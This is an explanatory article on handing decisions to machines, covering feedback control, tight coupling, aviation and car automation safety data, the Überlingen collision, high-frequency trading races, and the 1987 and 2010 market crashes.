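# Handing decisions to machines in trading and industry, and society's dependence on systems no one fully understands

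## What it means to hand a decision to a machine

A delegated decision is a choice that a machine makes and carries out under rules or goals that people set in advance. Stock markets, airliners, power grids and computer networks depend on such decisions. A trading program picks the moment to sell, an autopilot moves a wing's control surfaces, a protective relay disconnects an overloaded power line, and a router picks the path for a packet of data. People can usually change the rules later, but nobody reviews each choice before it takes effect. Often nobody could, because the machine finishes acting before a person would notice.

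### Lifting, advising and deciding

Automation covers more than delegated decisions. The US aviation regulator's design standard, the FAA's *Automation* (2003), defines it as the "independent accomplishment of a function" that a human formerly carried out. A steam hammer and an autopilot both fit that definition, but the hammer takes over only muscle work. The smith still judges where the blow should fall and when the iron is finished. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote that the operator of older machinery supplied "the initiative, the direction, the integration, and the criterion", while the mechanical parts merely extended the operator's body. In a delegated decision, people still supply the criterion, meaning the test of a good outcome, but they do so beforehand, and the machine applies it when the decision has to be made.

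Advice differs from a delegated decision because a person may ignore advice. The philosopher James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, gives the example of MYCIN, a medical program with more than 200 rules. It prompted a physician for laboratory results, allergies and the site of an infection, then recommended a drug treatment and could explain how it had reached its conclusion. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. The decision stayed with the physician, who was free to prescribe something else. The distinction is less clear in practice, because someone who has two seconds to accept a recommendation, and no other information, has hardly any more say than someone who isn't consulted.

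Moor argues that computers can make decisions, both in the narrow sense of arriving at a course of action, such as picking a card, and in a broad sense that includes finding and weighing the alternatives. His evidence for the broad sense is Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a formula, and adjusted the formula's weights as it played more games, until it beat a champion. Moor also does not think that deciding requires awareness, since drivers make complex choices in heavy traffic while thinking about something else.

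Moor distinguishes the ability to make decisions from the power to make them. He argues that people confuse the two when they object that a computer's users are the ones deciding. Many Americans may be able to make presidential decisions, but only one at a time has the authority. People can also give authority to a machine, and, as Moor writes, "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control". A machine can have much of one and little or none of the other. An excellent forecasting program has no power if a manager is free to discard its output. A household circuit breaker has complete power over its circuit, despite having almost no ability to make decisions. Any account of delegated decisions therefore has to include some very simple devices.

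### Four stages, four settings

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a single scale of automation with ten levels, from a person who does everything to a computer that acts without consulting anyone. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens kept the idea of levels but applied it separately to four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate one stage heavily and leave the next to a person.

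Suppose a pension fund wants to buy two million shares in one company. Large funds know they cannot buy that many at once, so they divide the purchase into smaller orders, as an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business describes. A person or a machine has to decide how to divide it.

| Stage | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | A trader watches prices and telephones brokers | A program records every quote and trade |
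| Analysing | The trader judges from experience how far the purchase will push up the price | The program forecasts the day's trading volume and the likely effect on the price |
| Choosing | The trader sets the size and time of each small order | The program sets both, within a price limit and a deadline |
| Acting | The trader enters each order by hand | The program sends the orders itself |

If a trading desk automates only the first two stages, gathering and analysing information, the program is just an adviser. If the program also chooses the trades but waits for the trader's click before sending them, the desk has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each action before the machine takes it. Without that approval, the orders are delegated decisions, although the fund still sets the price limit and can stop the program. Automating the last stage alone delegates no decisions,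 since the computer only transmits the trader's own instructions. The early stages still affect the person who approves the orders, because that person sees the market only through what the program has gathered and how it has analysed it.

According to the Stanford article, other firms' algorithms detect the fund's early purchases and buy the same shares, because the bulk of the order is expected to raise the price for a while. The price that the fund's program gathers at the first stage is then one that its own purchases at the fourth stage helped to raise.

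### Feedback, and what delay does to it

Such a circle is a feedback loop, in which a system's output returns as its input and either damps a change or enlarges it. The classic example is the governor that James Watt's firm fitted to its steam engines. Two heavy balls on hinged arms spin with the engine's shaft. Suppose the engine is driving a mill at a steady speed and the miller disengages one of the stones. The load drops and the engine speeds up. The faster spin swings the balls outwards, and the arms pull on a linkage that narrows the steam valve. Less steam reaches the engine, so it slows, the balls sink back and the valve opens again a little.

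This is negative feedback, because the correction opposes the change. A thermostat regulates a room's temperature in the same way. If a fitter connects the linkage backwards but changes nothing else, the balls open the valve as they swing out. More speed then brings more steam, which brings more speed, until the valve is fully open or something breaks. This is positive feedback, where "positive" means only that the change feeds itself.

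The physicist James Clerk Maxwell, in *On Governors* (1868), put the mechanism into equations. Let v be the engine's speed and V the speed its owner wants. P is the driving power, R the resistance, M the inertia of the machine, and F the strength of the correction for each unit of excess speed. For the simplest kind of regulator,

M · dv/dt = P − R − F(v − V).

Once the speed has settled, the left side is zero, so v = V + (P − R)/F. An engine with excess power therefore keeps running slightly faster than V. Maxwell called a device that leaves this error a moderator, a definition that includes Watt's governor. He reserved the name "governor" for devices that keep adjusting until the speed returns to V.

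Real machinery limits how large F can be, even though in the formula a correction ten times as strong leaves a tenth of the error. Maxwell reported on an adjustable governor built by the engineer Fleeming Jenkin. Stronger settings brought the speed back more quickly, until the governor began a "dancing motion" and the main shaft jerked. The moving parts of such a governor have mass and take time to respond, so the brake or valve is still correcting the old error when the speed has already returned to normal. The engine overshoots, and the next correction overshoots the other way. Maxwell worked out when Jenkin's design would be stable. The drag had to be large enough compared with the force of the correction, and it could be increased by, for instance, hanging a weight in a thick liquid.

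A bathroom shower shows the effect of delay on its own. The mathematician Chris Budd (2021), in *The shower equation*, considers a bather who adjusts the tap according to the water now arriving, while the effect of each adjustment takes d seconds to travel along the pipe. If T is the gap between the actual and the ideal temperature, and k measures how strongly the bather reacts, then

dT/dt = −k · T(t − d).

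Whether the water settles depends on the product of k, how fast the bather changes the temperature for each degree of error, and d, the delay in seconds. Below about 0.37 the water settles smoothly. Between 0.37 and about 1.57 it swings between too hot and too cold, but the swings die away. Above 1.57 they never settle. With a delay of four seconds, a bather who changes the temperature by 0.05 degrees a second for each degree of error has a product of 0.2 and a comfortable shower. At 0.25 degrees a second the product is 1, and there are a few unpleasant swings. At 0.5 degrees a second the product is 2 and the shower is uncontrollable, even though each correction is in the right direction for the temperature four seconds earlier. A shorter pipe or gentler corrections would fix the problem. The same arithmetic suggests that a faster or more forceful machine also needs fresher information to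 stay steady.

### Tight coupling and interactive complexity

While a governor is a single feedback loop on one engine, other systems have thousands of connected parts. The sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984; new edition 1999) provides two terms for such systems that engineers and regulators still use. He developed them from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where four small failures combined and much of the reactor core melted.

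Tight coupling is a mechanical term for the absence of slack between two parts. In a tightly coupled system, a fault in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. According to Perrow, the process in such a system cannot wait, its steps must come in a fixed order, only one method leads to the goal, and there are few spare supplies or people. Designers have to build in any buffers or substitutes, because there will be no time to improvise them. In *The paradox of progress*, András Tilcsik gives the everyday example of the American Thanksgiving dinner, which has a fixed date, one turkey and one oven. If the cook ruins the turkey, the meal cannot be moved to the following week. Making spaghetti sauce is less tightly coupled, because the sauce can be kept in the freezer for a month.

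Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another outside the planned sequence, in ways the people in charge did not expect or cannot see. In Perrow's household example, someone misses an important appointment. A ruined coffee pot delays them, and in the rush they leave their keys inside the locked flat. A friend has the spare key, the neighbour's car has a broken generator, and no taxis are free because of a bus strike. Each failure is trivial and had a backup, but nobody planning the morning would have connected the coffee with the loaned key.

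A system can have either property without the other. In his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow classes a dam as tightly coupled but simple, because when it fails the water can't be held back, but everyone understands what has happened. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since its staff can find a substitute for an absent teacher or retract a mistaken decision. In a system with both properties, he argued, small failures will sooner or later combine into an accident that no operator can understand in time. He called such accidents "normal" because they result from the system's structure, though he stressed that they may be rare. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept the two risk factors but consider his conclusion too pessimistic.

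Ohio University's *Book Review* of Perrow's work measures a system's speed against human thinking time, a standard that matters for delegated decisions. By that standard, two trading programs that exchange orders every millisecond are tightly coupled from their supervisors' point of view, even if each program has ample time to respond to the other.

### From the governor to the AI agent

Watt's partner Matthew Boulton saw a spinning-ball regulator at work on the millstones of a London flour mill, and by the end of the 1780s the firm had put one on its steam engine. According to Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control*, the partners sought no patent and tried to keep the device secret, but a rival had copied it by 1793. Nineteenth-century engineers built relay governors, in which the part that senses the speed only triggers a separate source of power, so a faint signal can move a heavy valve.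 Elmer Sperry used gyroscopes to hold ships on course, and in 1914 he and his son Lawrence demonstrated an aircraft stabiliser in Paris. By the mid-1930s several airlines flew long routes with Sperry autopilots. In the 1980s stock traders began using program trading, in which computers followed preset rules to send orders for whole baskets of shares. People now also hand decisions to AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. The owner of a steam engine set a speed and a pilot set a heading, but the user of an agent may state only the result and leave the steps to the machine.

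Three claims about this history need testing. The first is that people hand decisions to machines where humans are too slow or make too many mistakes, though lower labour costs or pressure from competitors might explain the change equally well. The second is that delegation makes systems fragile, so that a system with fewer everyday errors is open to sudden, larger failures. The third is that when a society needs less skill from the people who used to do the work, it comes to depend on its machines in a new way, because it can no longer take the decisions back without unbearable expense or disruption. Few people could grow their own food or repair their own telephone before any of this began, so anyone making this claim has to show what is new about the dependence.

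## Why decisions move from people to machines

Someone waiting for a light to come on takes about a fifth of a second to press a button when it does. People react more slowly when surprised, so a driver who isn't expecting a stopped car ahead takes around a second and a half to start braking. Some decisions have to take effect sooner than that, which is reason enough to use a machine for them.

### Deadlines that people cannot meet

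When a fallen tree short-circuits a high-voltage line, the surge of current can wreck equipment and push power stations out of step with the rest of the grid. A protective relay detects the fault and opens a circuit breaker. A Grid Code document from NESO, the operator of Britain's electricity system, gives fault clearance times of 80 milliseconds at 400 kilovolts, 100 at 275 kilovolts and 120 at 132 kilovolts and below. Even an engineer waiting to press a button couldn't react within 80 milliseconds, so the grid's owners must either delegate the decision to a machine or go without protection.

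How soon a car must brake depends on how far away the obstacle is. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, about 14 metres a second, when an obstacle appears 25 metres ahead. If the driver takes a second and a half to react, the car covers 21 metres before it starts to brake. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it needs another 14 metres to stop, but only 4 are left, so it hits the obstacle at about 42 kilometres an hour. If an automatic system needed 0.3 seconds to react, the same brakes would stop the car 7 metres short of the obstacle.

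With trains, reflexes matter much less. A train at 300 kilometres an hour that slows by 1 metre per second squared needs almost 3.5 kilometres to stop, and a driver's delay of one second adds only 83 metres. The greater danger is that a driver misses a signal or misjudges the braking point. The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) explains how the European Train Control System guards against these errors. Several times a second, an on-board computer calculates how far the train would travel if the emergency brake came on now. It uses the train's speed, the slope of the track and the deceleration that the brakes can guarantee, and allows for the worst-case error in the speed reading. The driver first sees an indication that it is time to brake. If the train then exceeds the permitted speed, the system gives a more visible and audible warning and allows some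 extra time to respond. Beyond a final point, it will "bypass the human in charge" and apply the brakes. The driver decides when to brake until it is nearly too late, so the system mainly guards against error.

### Fewer accidents

Airliners provide the longest record of how automation affects accident rates. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026) sorts passenger and cargo jets into four generations. Each rate below is an average over the ten years ending in the year shown.

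| Generation and first service | New equipment | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| First, 1952 | Dials and gauges, early autopilots | 2.45 (about 1981) |
| Second, 1964 | More elaborate autopilots, automatic throttle | 1.11 (about 2008) |
| Third, 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 (2025) |
| Fourth, 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 (2025) |

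The fall from 2.45 to 0.04 exaggerates the effect of automation because the figures come from different decades, and in the meantime airlines improved their training and regulators tightened their rules. Airbus gives both part of the credit. The third and fourth generations are a fairer comparison because they were flying at the same time, and the newer jets' rate is less than a third of the older ones'. Even so, the older jets may fly for different airlines and into different airports. Airbus also has a commercial interest in the result, since its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. It left out the Boeing 787 crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause. Including it would raise the fourth generation's rate by about 0.01 at most.

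The types of accident are more persuasive evidence, because the crashes that each new technology was meant to prevent became much less frequent. Crashes in which a crew flies a controllable aircraft into the ground were 87% less frequent in the third generation of aircraft, which introduced terrain warnings, than in the second. Crashes after a loss of control in flight were 91% less frequent in the fourth generation, which uses fly-by-wire controls, than in the third. In fly-by-wire aircraft, computers relay the pilot's commands and can limit one that would otherwise stall the aircraft. Only this limit is a delegated decision, since a terrain warning leaves the crew to decide what to do. The rates also include accidents to which automation contributed, such as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

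For cars, the best evidence comes from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US government. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. The analysts didn't know how far each car had travelled, so they measured exposure using other crashes that automatic braking should not affect. If cars without automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead 100 times for every 100 of these control crashes, and cars with it did so 51 times, the estimated reduction would be 49%. The full statistical model also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

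Cars with automatic emergency braking had 49.1% fewer front-to-rear crashes, and 41.8% fewer that killed or seriously injured someone. PARTS suggests that the reduction was smaller for the worst crashes because they more often involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems are not designed to handle. The version that detects pedestrians and cyclists was much less effective, with a reduction of 8.5% and a range of uncertainty from 3.6% to 13.2%. The analysts knew only whether a car left the factory with the equipment, and some drivers may have switched it off.

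The same study offers weak evidence that systems that act prevent more crashes than systems that only advise. Cars that only warned the driver about drifting out of a lane had about 2% fewer single-vehicle crashes off the road, which could be due to chance. Cars that could also steer back into the lane had about 5% fewer, which is unlikely to be due to chance, although the margins of error for the two results overlap.

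Good results do not guarantee adoption. In May 2024 the US road safety regulator ordered carmakers to meet an automatic braking standard by September 2029. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) write in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that litigation, further regulatory action and a freeze by the Trump administration have made it uncertain whether the rule will take effect, and in what form.

### Conflicting instructions over Überlingen

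On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 freighter with a crew of two were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both aircraft had TCAS, a system whose computers exchange signals so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. The air traffic controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

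The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller and the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. They would also have passed safely if the Tupolev had descended as the controller asked and the Boeing had stayed level. The controller did not know what TCAS had instructed.

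German investigators found that the rules on using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, changed its procedures. Pilots must now follow a TCAS instruction even when it conflicts with a controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

That rule gave TCAS more authority without changing how it works. In Moor's terms, the system already had the ability to make the decision, and the rule gave it the power, although on most aircraft a pilot still moves the controls. It makes sense to prefer the machine in the last minute before a collision, because it coordinates both aircraft at once and its information is fresher than a controller's radar picture. But the system protects people only if both crews obey it. At Überlingen one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller,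 which was worse than leaving the decision entirely to either.

### What an average error rate hides

Suppose the clerks at an invented payments company make 1,000 errors a year, and each costs 100 dollars to put right. Their errors cost 100,000 dollars a year. A machine could do the same work with 100 errors a year, at a cost of 10,000 dollars. Once every ten years, however, a fault in its program would affect every payment at once. If that failure costs L dollars, the machine is cheaper only when

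10,000 + L/10 < 100,000,

which means that L has to be below 900,000 dollars.

The machine's average error rate is about 90% lower than the clerks', but that rate doesn't reflect how much each error costs. It is the same whether the large failure costs 9,000 dollars or 90 million. It also doesn't reflect timing, so 1,000 small losses spread over a year count the same as losses that arrive together. A company with 300,000 dollars in reserve can budget for the clerks' mistakes, but a machine failure costing 800,000 dollars would bankrupt it, even though the machine is cheaper by the formula.

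A trial might not reveal the problem. If the large failure has a one in ten chance of happening each year, a five-year trial has a 59% chance of missing it, and the company would then see a saving of 90,000 dollars every year. The company would also have little basis for estimating how often the failure occurs. If it occurred once every five years instead of ten, the machine would save money overall only if each failure cost less than 450,000 dollars.

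Real failures can be far rarer. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights between 2021 and 2025. There were eight fatal accidents in 2025, so a new fault that added one crash every ten years would be almost impossible to detect in the totals. Engineers have to look for such faults in the design because they can't detect them from the accident rate in time.

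In the same example, other motives can override the case based on error. If the machine also saves 60,000 dollars a year in wages, the company can tolerate a failure costing up to 1.5 million dollars. If there are no wage savings but customers bear half of the damage, the company comes out ahead with a failure costing up to 1.8 million dollars in total. Automating can therefore be profitable for the company even when it leaves the company and its customers worse off overall.

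### When competitors set the deadline

In financial markets, a trader has to be faster than other traders, so no speed is fast enough for everyone, whereas a short circuit develops at the same speed whatever other grid operators do. This competition for speed is clearest in high-frequency trading, which profits from reacting within thousandths or millionths of a second. It is a form of algorithmic trading, in which a program chooses the timing, price or size of orders.

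Suppose a firm offers to sell a share for £10.00, and news arrives that makes the share worth £10.05. The firm tries to cancel its offer while rivals try to buy at the old price. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so whoever's message arrives first wins, even if everyone saw the news at the same instant. Traders call the rivals' tactic sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage.

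In 2015 Cramton, Budish and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argued that this race is a symptom of flawed market design. A simplified version of their model has N equally fast firms. One of them posts prices at which it will buy and sell, and earns half the gap between the two prices, s/2, each time an ordinary investor trades. Investors arrive a times a day. News makes the posted prices out of date b times a day, and a firm that loses the race then loses L on average. All N firms are equally likely to win, so the firm that posts prices loses with probability (N − 1)/N. Its daily profit is

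a · s/2 − b · L · (N − 1)/N,

while each of the other firms earns b · L/N. Firms can choose either role, so the two profits have to be equal, and that gives

a · s/2 = b · L.

Investors thus pay the whole cost of sniping through a wider gap between buying and selling prices. This cost does not depend on the number of racers, so adding more does not make trading cheaper. Faster equipment does not make it cheaper either, because it changes who wins but not the size of the prize.

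A simple example shows why the firms keep buying speed anyway. Two firms share a prize of 100 million dollars a year, and a faster data link costs 30 million. If neither buys the link, each earns 50 million. If only one buys it, that firm wins every race and earns 70 million after paying for the link, while the other earns nothing. If both buy it, they are equally fast again and earn 20 million each. Each firm does better by buying, whatever the other does, so both end up with 20 million instead of 50. An agreement to stop would help the firms but not the investors, who would still pay the 100 million.

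At first, researchers could not easily measure these races because ordinary market data leave out the losers' messages. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, obtained the London Stock Exchange's full record, including failed attempts to trade or cancel, for 43 trading days in 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to act on the same price, some succeeded and some failed, and the second message arrived too soon to be a reaction to the first. The fastest traders needed at least 29 microseconds (millionths of a second) to react to a message from the exchange, and the exchange typically took another 150 to process an order.

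The 100 largest British shares had an average of 537 races a day each, or roughly one a minute, though the median share had 352. The gap between the first success and the first failure was most often between 5 and 10 microseconds, with a median of 46 and a mean of 79. In about 4% of races, the message that arrived first lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. The races in an average share lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for about 22% of trading volume. Six firms won 82% of the races.

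The average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate the annual total at about £60 million in Britain and, by extrapolation, about $5 billion in stock markets worldwide. Other definitions of a race give worldwide estimates from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The cost to investors is roughly half a basis point, or 50p on a £10,000 trade, and they conclude that ordinary households saving for retirement need not worry about it. Large investors have more reason to care, because ending the races would reduce the market's cost of liquidity by an estimated 17%. Liquidity is how much investors can buy or sell at once without moving the price far.

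### Cheaper trading without the race

Automation has also saved investors money. Aquilina and colleagues, who are critical of the race for trading speed, write that the move from human dealers to electronic markets clearly improved trading costs and liquidity. They list a 2011 study by Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld among the key studies. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began to publish its price quotes automatically, for a few groups of shares at a time, which let the economists compare shares that had already switched with shares that had not. Algorithmic trading increased after the switch, and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed for large companies' shares.

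Most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before traders competed over microseconds. This suggests that investors gained from replacing slow, expensive manual trading, and that later competition to cut delays further added little. The timing does not prove this, since other market rules changed in the same years. Romero (2015) reports in *The Need for (Trading) Speed* that defenders of high-frequency trading say it makes markets more efficient and liquid, while critics worry about instability and about investors who cannot afford the equipment.

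Cramton and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions, which would keep trading automated but remove the race. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them at a single price. A firm 5 microseconds faster than its rivals would benefit only if news arrived in the last 5 microseconds, or one 20,000th, of that interval. If several firms saw the news before the auction closed, they would have to outbid one another, and the price would rise towards the share's new value. The firm with the outdated offer would sell at that higher price, so it could afford to quote investors a narrower gap between its buying and selling prices.

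In a submission to the US futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim added that continuous markets are unstable because their design assumes infinitely fast computers. They expected batch auctions to reduce the risk of small flash crashes, in which prices fall very fast and mostly recover within minutes.

The London data strongly suggest that latency arbitrage is widespread, although Bill Harts, who ran a lobby group for high-frequency traders, called this "a myth" in 2016. Batch auctions have drawbacks as a solution, however. A trader who buys in one market and sells in another to limit risk would have to wait for the auction without knowing whether the first half of the trade will go through. Firms would also still have some reason to race for the last moment before each auction, although they would gain much less by winning.

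If only one exchange adopted the auctions, it might also lose business. American shares trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, so customers who want to deal immediately could go elsewhere. Some exchanges have proposed speed bumps, which delay certain orders by a fraction of a second, but regulators have not agreed on those either.

Withdrawing from the race is even harder for a single trading firm. If it handed its price quotes back to human dealers, each outdated offer would stay open for at least a fifth of a second, about 7,000 times as long as the fastest rivals in the London data needed to react.

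## How automated trading can turn a large sale into a crash

In 1987 human dealers still set the prices on the New York Stock Exchange, but many large investors already used computer models to decide when to sell. From the close of trading on 13 October to the close on 19 October, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by 31%. On the last day it fell by 22.6%, against 12.8% on the worst day of the 1929 crash. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which Ronald Reagan set up under the banker Nicholas Brady, concluded that bad economic news had started the decline and that "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" had then made it worse.

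### A rule that sells because prices fell

Much of that selling came from portfolio insurance, a strategy pension funds used to gain from rising prices while limiting their losses in a fall. The funds followed a model, moving from stocks into cash as prices fell and back into stocks as prices rose.

In a simple version with invented numbers, a fund is worth 100, and its managers never want it to fall below a floor of 80. The difference of 20 is the cushion. The rule is to hold stocks worth four times the cushion, so the fund has 80 in stocks and 20 in cash. If stocks fall by 10%, the fund's stocks are worth 72 and the whole fund is worth 92. The cushion is now 12, the target for stocks drops to 48, and the fund must sell 24, a third of its stocks. If prices fall by another 10%, it must sell 14.4 more.

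The rule protects the floor only if the fund can sell in time. If prices dropped by more than 25% before the fund sold anything, its value would fall below the floor, because a 25% loss on 80 uses up the whole cushion.

The models that funds used in 1987 were more elaborate. According to the task force, a fund following a typical model would sell more than 20% of its portfolio after a 10% fall. Most insurers sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a basket of stocks, because these were quicker and cheaper to trade than the stocks themselves. People still passed on some of the instructions, so not every sale was strictly a delegated decision, though a manager who always follows the model only delays the sale.

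### How a small fall becomes a large one

One fund that follows such a rule barely moves the market. In October 1987, however, portfolio insurance covered between $60 billion and $90 billion of stocks, and the insurers' sales lowered the same prices that their models were responding to. This is positive feedback. Let g be the further fall that each unit of fall causes by forcing someone to sell. A first fall of 2% then causes a second one of 2% times g, which causes a third of 2% times g², and so on. If g is below 1, the series adds up to

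total fall = first fall / (1 − g).

When g is 0.5, a first fall of 2% becomes 4%. When g is 0.9 it becomes 20%, and at 0.95 it becomes 40%. When g is close to 1, a small change in it affects the total fall more than how bad the original news was. When g is 1 or above, the total has no limit, and prices keep falling until the sellers have finished, new buyers arrive or somebody closes the market.

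The value of g depends on how much the rule sells for each 1% fall and how far that sale lowers the price. If funds with $60 billion in stocks sell 20% of them after a 10% fall, they sell $1.2 billion for each percentage point of the decline. If a sale of that size lowers prices by 0.5%, g is 0.5. If half the buyers withdraw and the same sale lowers prices by 1%, g rises to 1 and the market becomes unstable, even though nobody has changed the model.

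### From Wednesday to Monday

On Wednesday 14 October the US government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than the markets expected, and members of Congress filed a bill to end tax benefits for financing takeovers. Stocks fell, and portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to $530 million of stocks that day, $965 million on Thursday and $2.1 billion on Friday. Index arbitrageurs, who profit from gaps between the prices of futures and the underlying stocks, bought the cheap futures in Chicago and sold stocks in New York, which spread the selling from the futures market to the stock market.

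The market had fallen by about 10% by Friday's close. Under their models, the insurers should therefore have made at least $12 billion of sales, but they had made less than $4 billion. One adviser told a client over the weekend to sell 70% of its remaining stocks on Monday. Other traders understood the strategy and could see that the insurers were behind on their sales. They sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices, so each fall set off sales both by the insurers and by people who expected the insurers to sell.

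On Monday morning there were so many sell orders that many dealers on the New York exchange could not open trading in their stocks for an hour. The published index still used Friday's closing prices for those stocks, so futures looked far too cheap by comparison. Arbitrageurs reasonably sold stocks to exploit the apparent gap, but the index was out of date and they got much lower prices than they had expected. They rushed to buy futures to cover themselves, and the market rallied for about an hour. After midday the exchange's automated order system was no longer useful for arbitrage, and stock and futures prices diverged.

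This is a case of correlated behaviour, in which many machines act alike because they share data, design or instructions. Any one fund selling alone could have sold its stocks easily. The task force argued that this "illusion of liquidity" led the insurers to adopt a strategy that could not work for all of them at once.

### Could the insurers' sales have been enough?

The US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (1988), disagreed with the task force in its own report on the crash. It argued that the spiral theory described at most a brief realignment between futures and stocks, caused by a change in what investors thought stocks were worth. Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with portfolio insurance, pointed out that insurers' sales on 19 October were only 0.2% of the value of the stock market, and asked how sales that small could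 lower prices by 20%.

Kyle and Obizhaeva argue in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (2023) that time effectively passes faster in a busy market, so that a day of trading in index futures corresponds to about 225 days of trading in a single, less active stock. Selling 5% of a day's volume in the futures is therefore like selling 5% of a day's volume in the stock every day for 225 days. They calibrated the effect of sales on prices using about 400,000 orders in American stocks between 2001 and 2005, and their model predicts that the insurers' sales would lower prices by 16.77% in the 1987 crash. The actual fall was 32%. The usual assumption, based on studies of individual stocks, is that selling 1% of all shares lowers prices by about 1%, which would explain a fall of only 0.63%.

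The dispute is in effect about the size of g. The task force's figures imply that American stocks were worth about $3.75 trillion before the crash. On the usual assumption, a sale of $1.2 billion would lower prices by about 0.03%, so g would be 0.03 and the feedback negligible. Kyle and Obizhaeva's price effect is about 27 times larger, which puts g at roughly 0.85 and turns an initial 3% fall into a 20% fall. The calculation is very rough, and with $90 billion of insured stocks instead of $60 billion, g would be above 1.

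Even their estimate attributes about half of the fall to other causes. London's index had fallen 10% by midday on Monday, before New York opened, though part of that fall was catching up after a storm closed the London market on Friday. Kyle also worked on the task force's staff, so his later paper isn't an independent assessment of its conclusions. Still, the insurers' defence depended on an estimate of how easily the market could absorb large sales, and 19 October was strong evidence against that estimate.

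### Thirteen minutes in May 2010

By 2010 machines were also timing and sending each order. On 6 May that year, US stock prices collapsed and recovered in about half an hour, an event now known as the flash crash. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), written with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, traces the crash to a single order.

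At 2:32 p.m. in New York, on a day when worries about European debt had already pushed prices down, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. The company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, owned stocks and wanted protection against a further fall. It set the program to keep its sales at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute and gave it no instructions about price or time.

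A busy market can usually absorb more sales, but volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. If fast traders sell 100 contracts to one another ten times, they add 1,000 to the volume, and a program set to sell 9% of volume then sells 90 more contracts even though no new investor has arrived. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times as high as earlier in the day, so the program sold nearly eight times as fast. The official report found that the sale took about 20 minutes. A few months earlier, the company had taken more than five hours to make a sale of similar size with a mixture of manual and automated trading.

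At first, high-frequency traders, ordinary investors and arbitrageurs bought what the program sold. Using confidential records that identify the account behind every trade, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) found in *The Flash Crash* that the high-frequency traders bought about 3,000 contracts in the first ten minutes, then began to sell them aggressively. From about 2:42 the price dropped steeply. The high-frequency traders sold many of their contracts to each other, and the buyers also wanted to get rid of them. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, 49% of the total volume, while their combined holdings changed by only about 200. Kirilenko and colleagues call this the "hot potato" effect.

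By 2:45:28, outstanding buy orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange did not match them (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). The pause was meant to keep the next trades from setting off stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a chosen level. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. The E-mini had lost 5.1% in 13 minutes, and it gained 6.4% in the next 23.

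The disruption was worse in individual stocks, because many firms had switched off their trading systems when prices began to move so fast. Some of the remaining quotes were placeholders that nobody expected to use. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

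### The seller, the fast traders and the spoofer

The account records support the view that the market ran short of buyers. During the 13 minutes of the fall, investors reducing their holdings that day sold a net 83,599 contracts, while investors adding to theirs bought a net 49,665. That left a gap of about 34,000 contracts, close to the 35,000 that the fund's program sold in that time. Traders with mixed strategies, such as arbitrage, filled most of the gap, but only at much lower prices.

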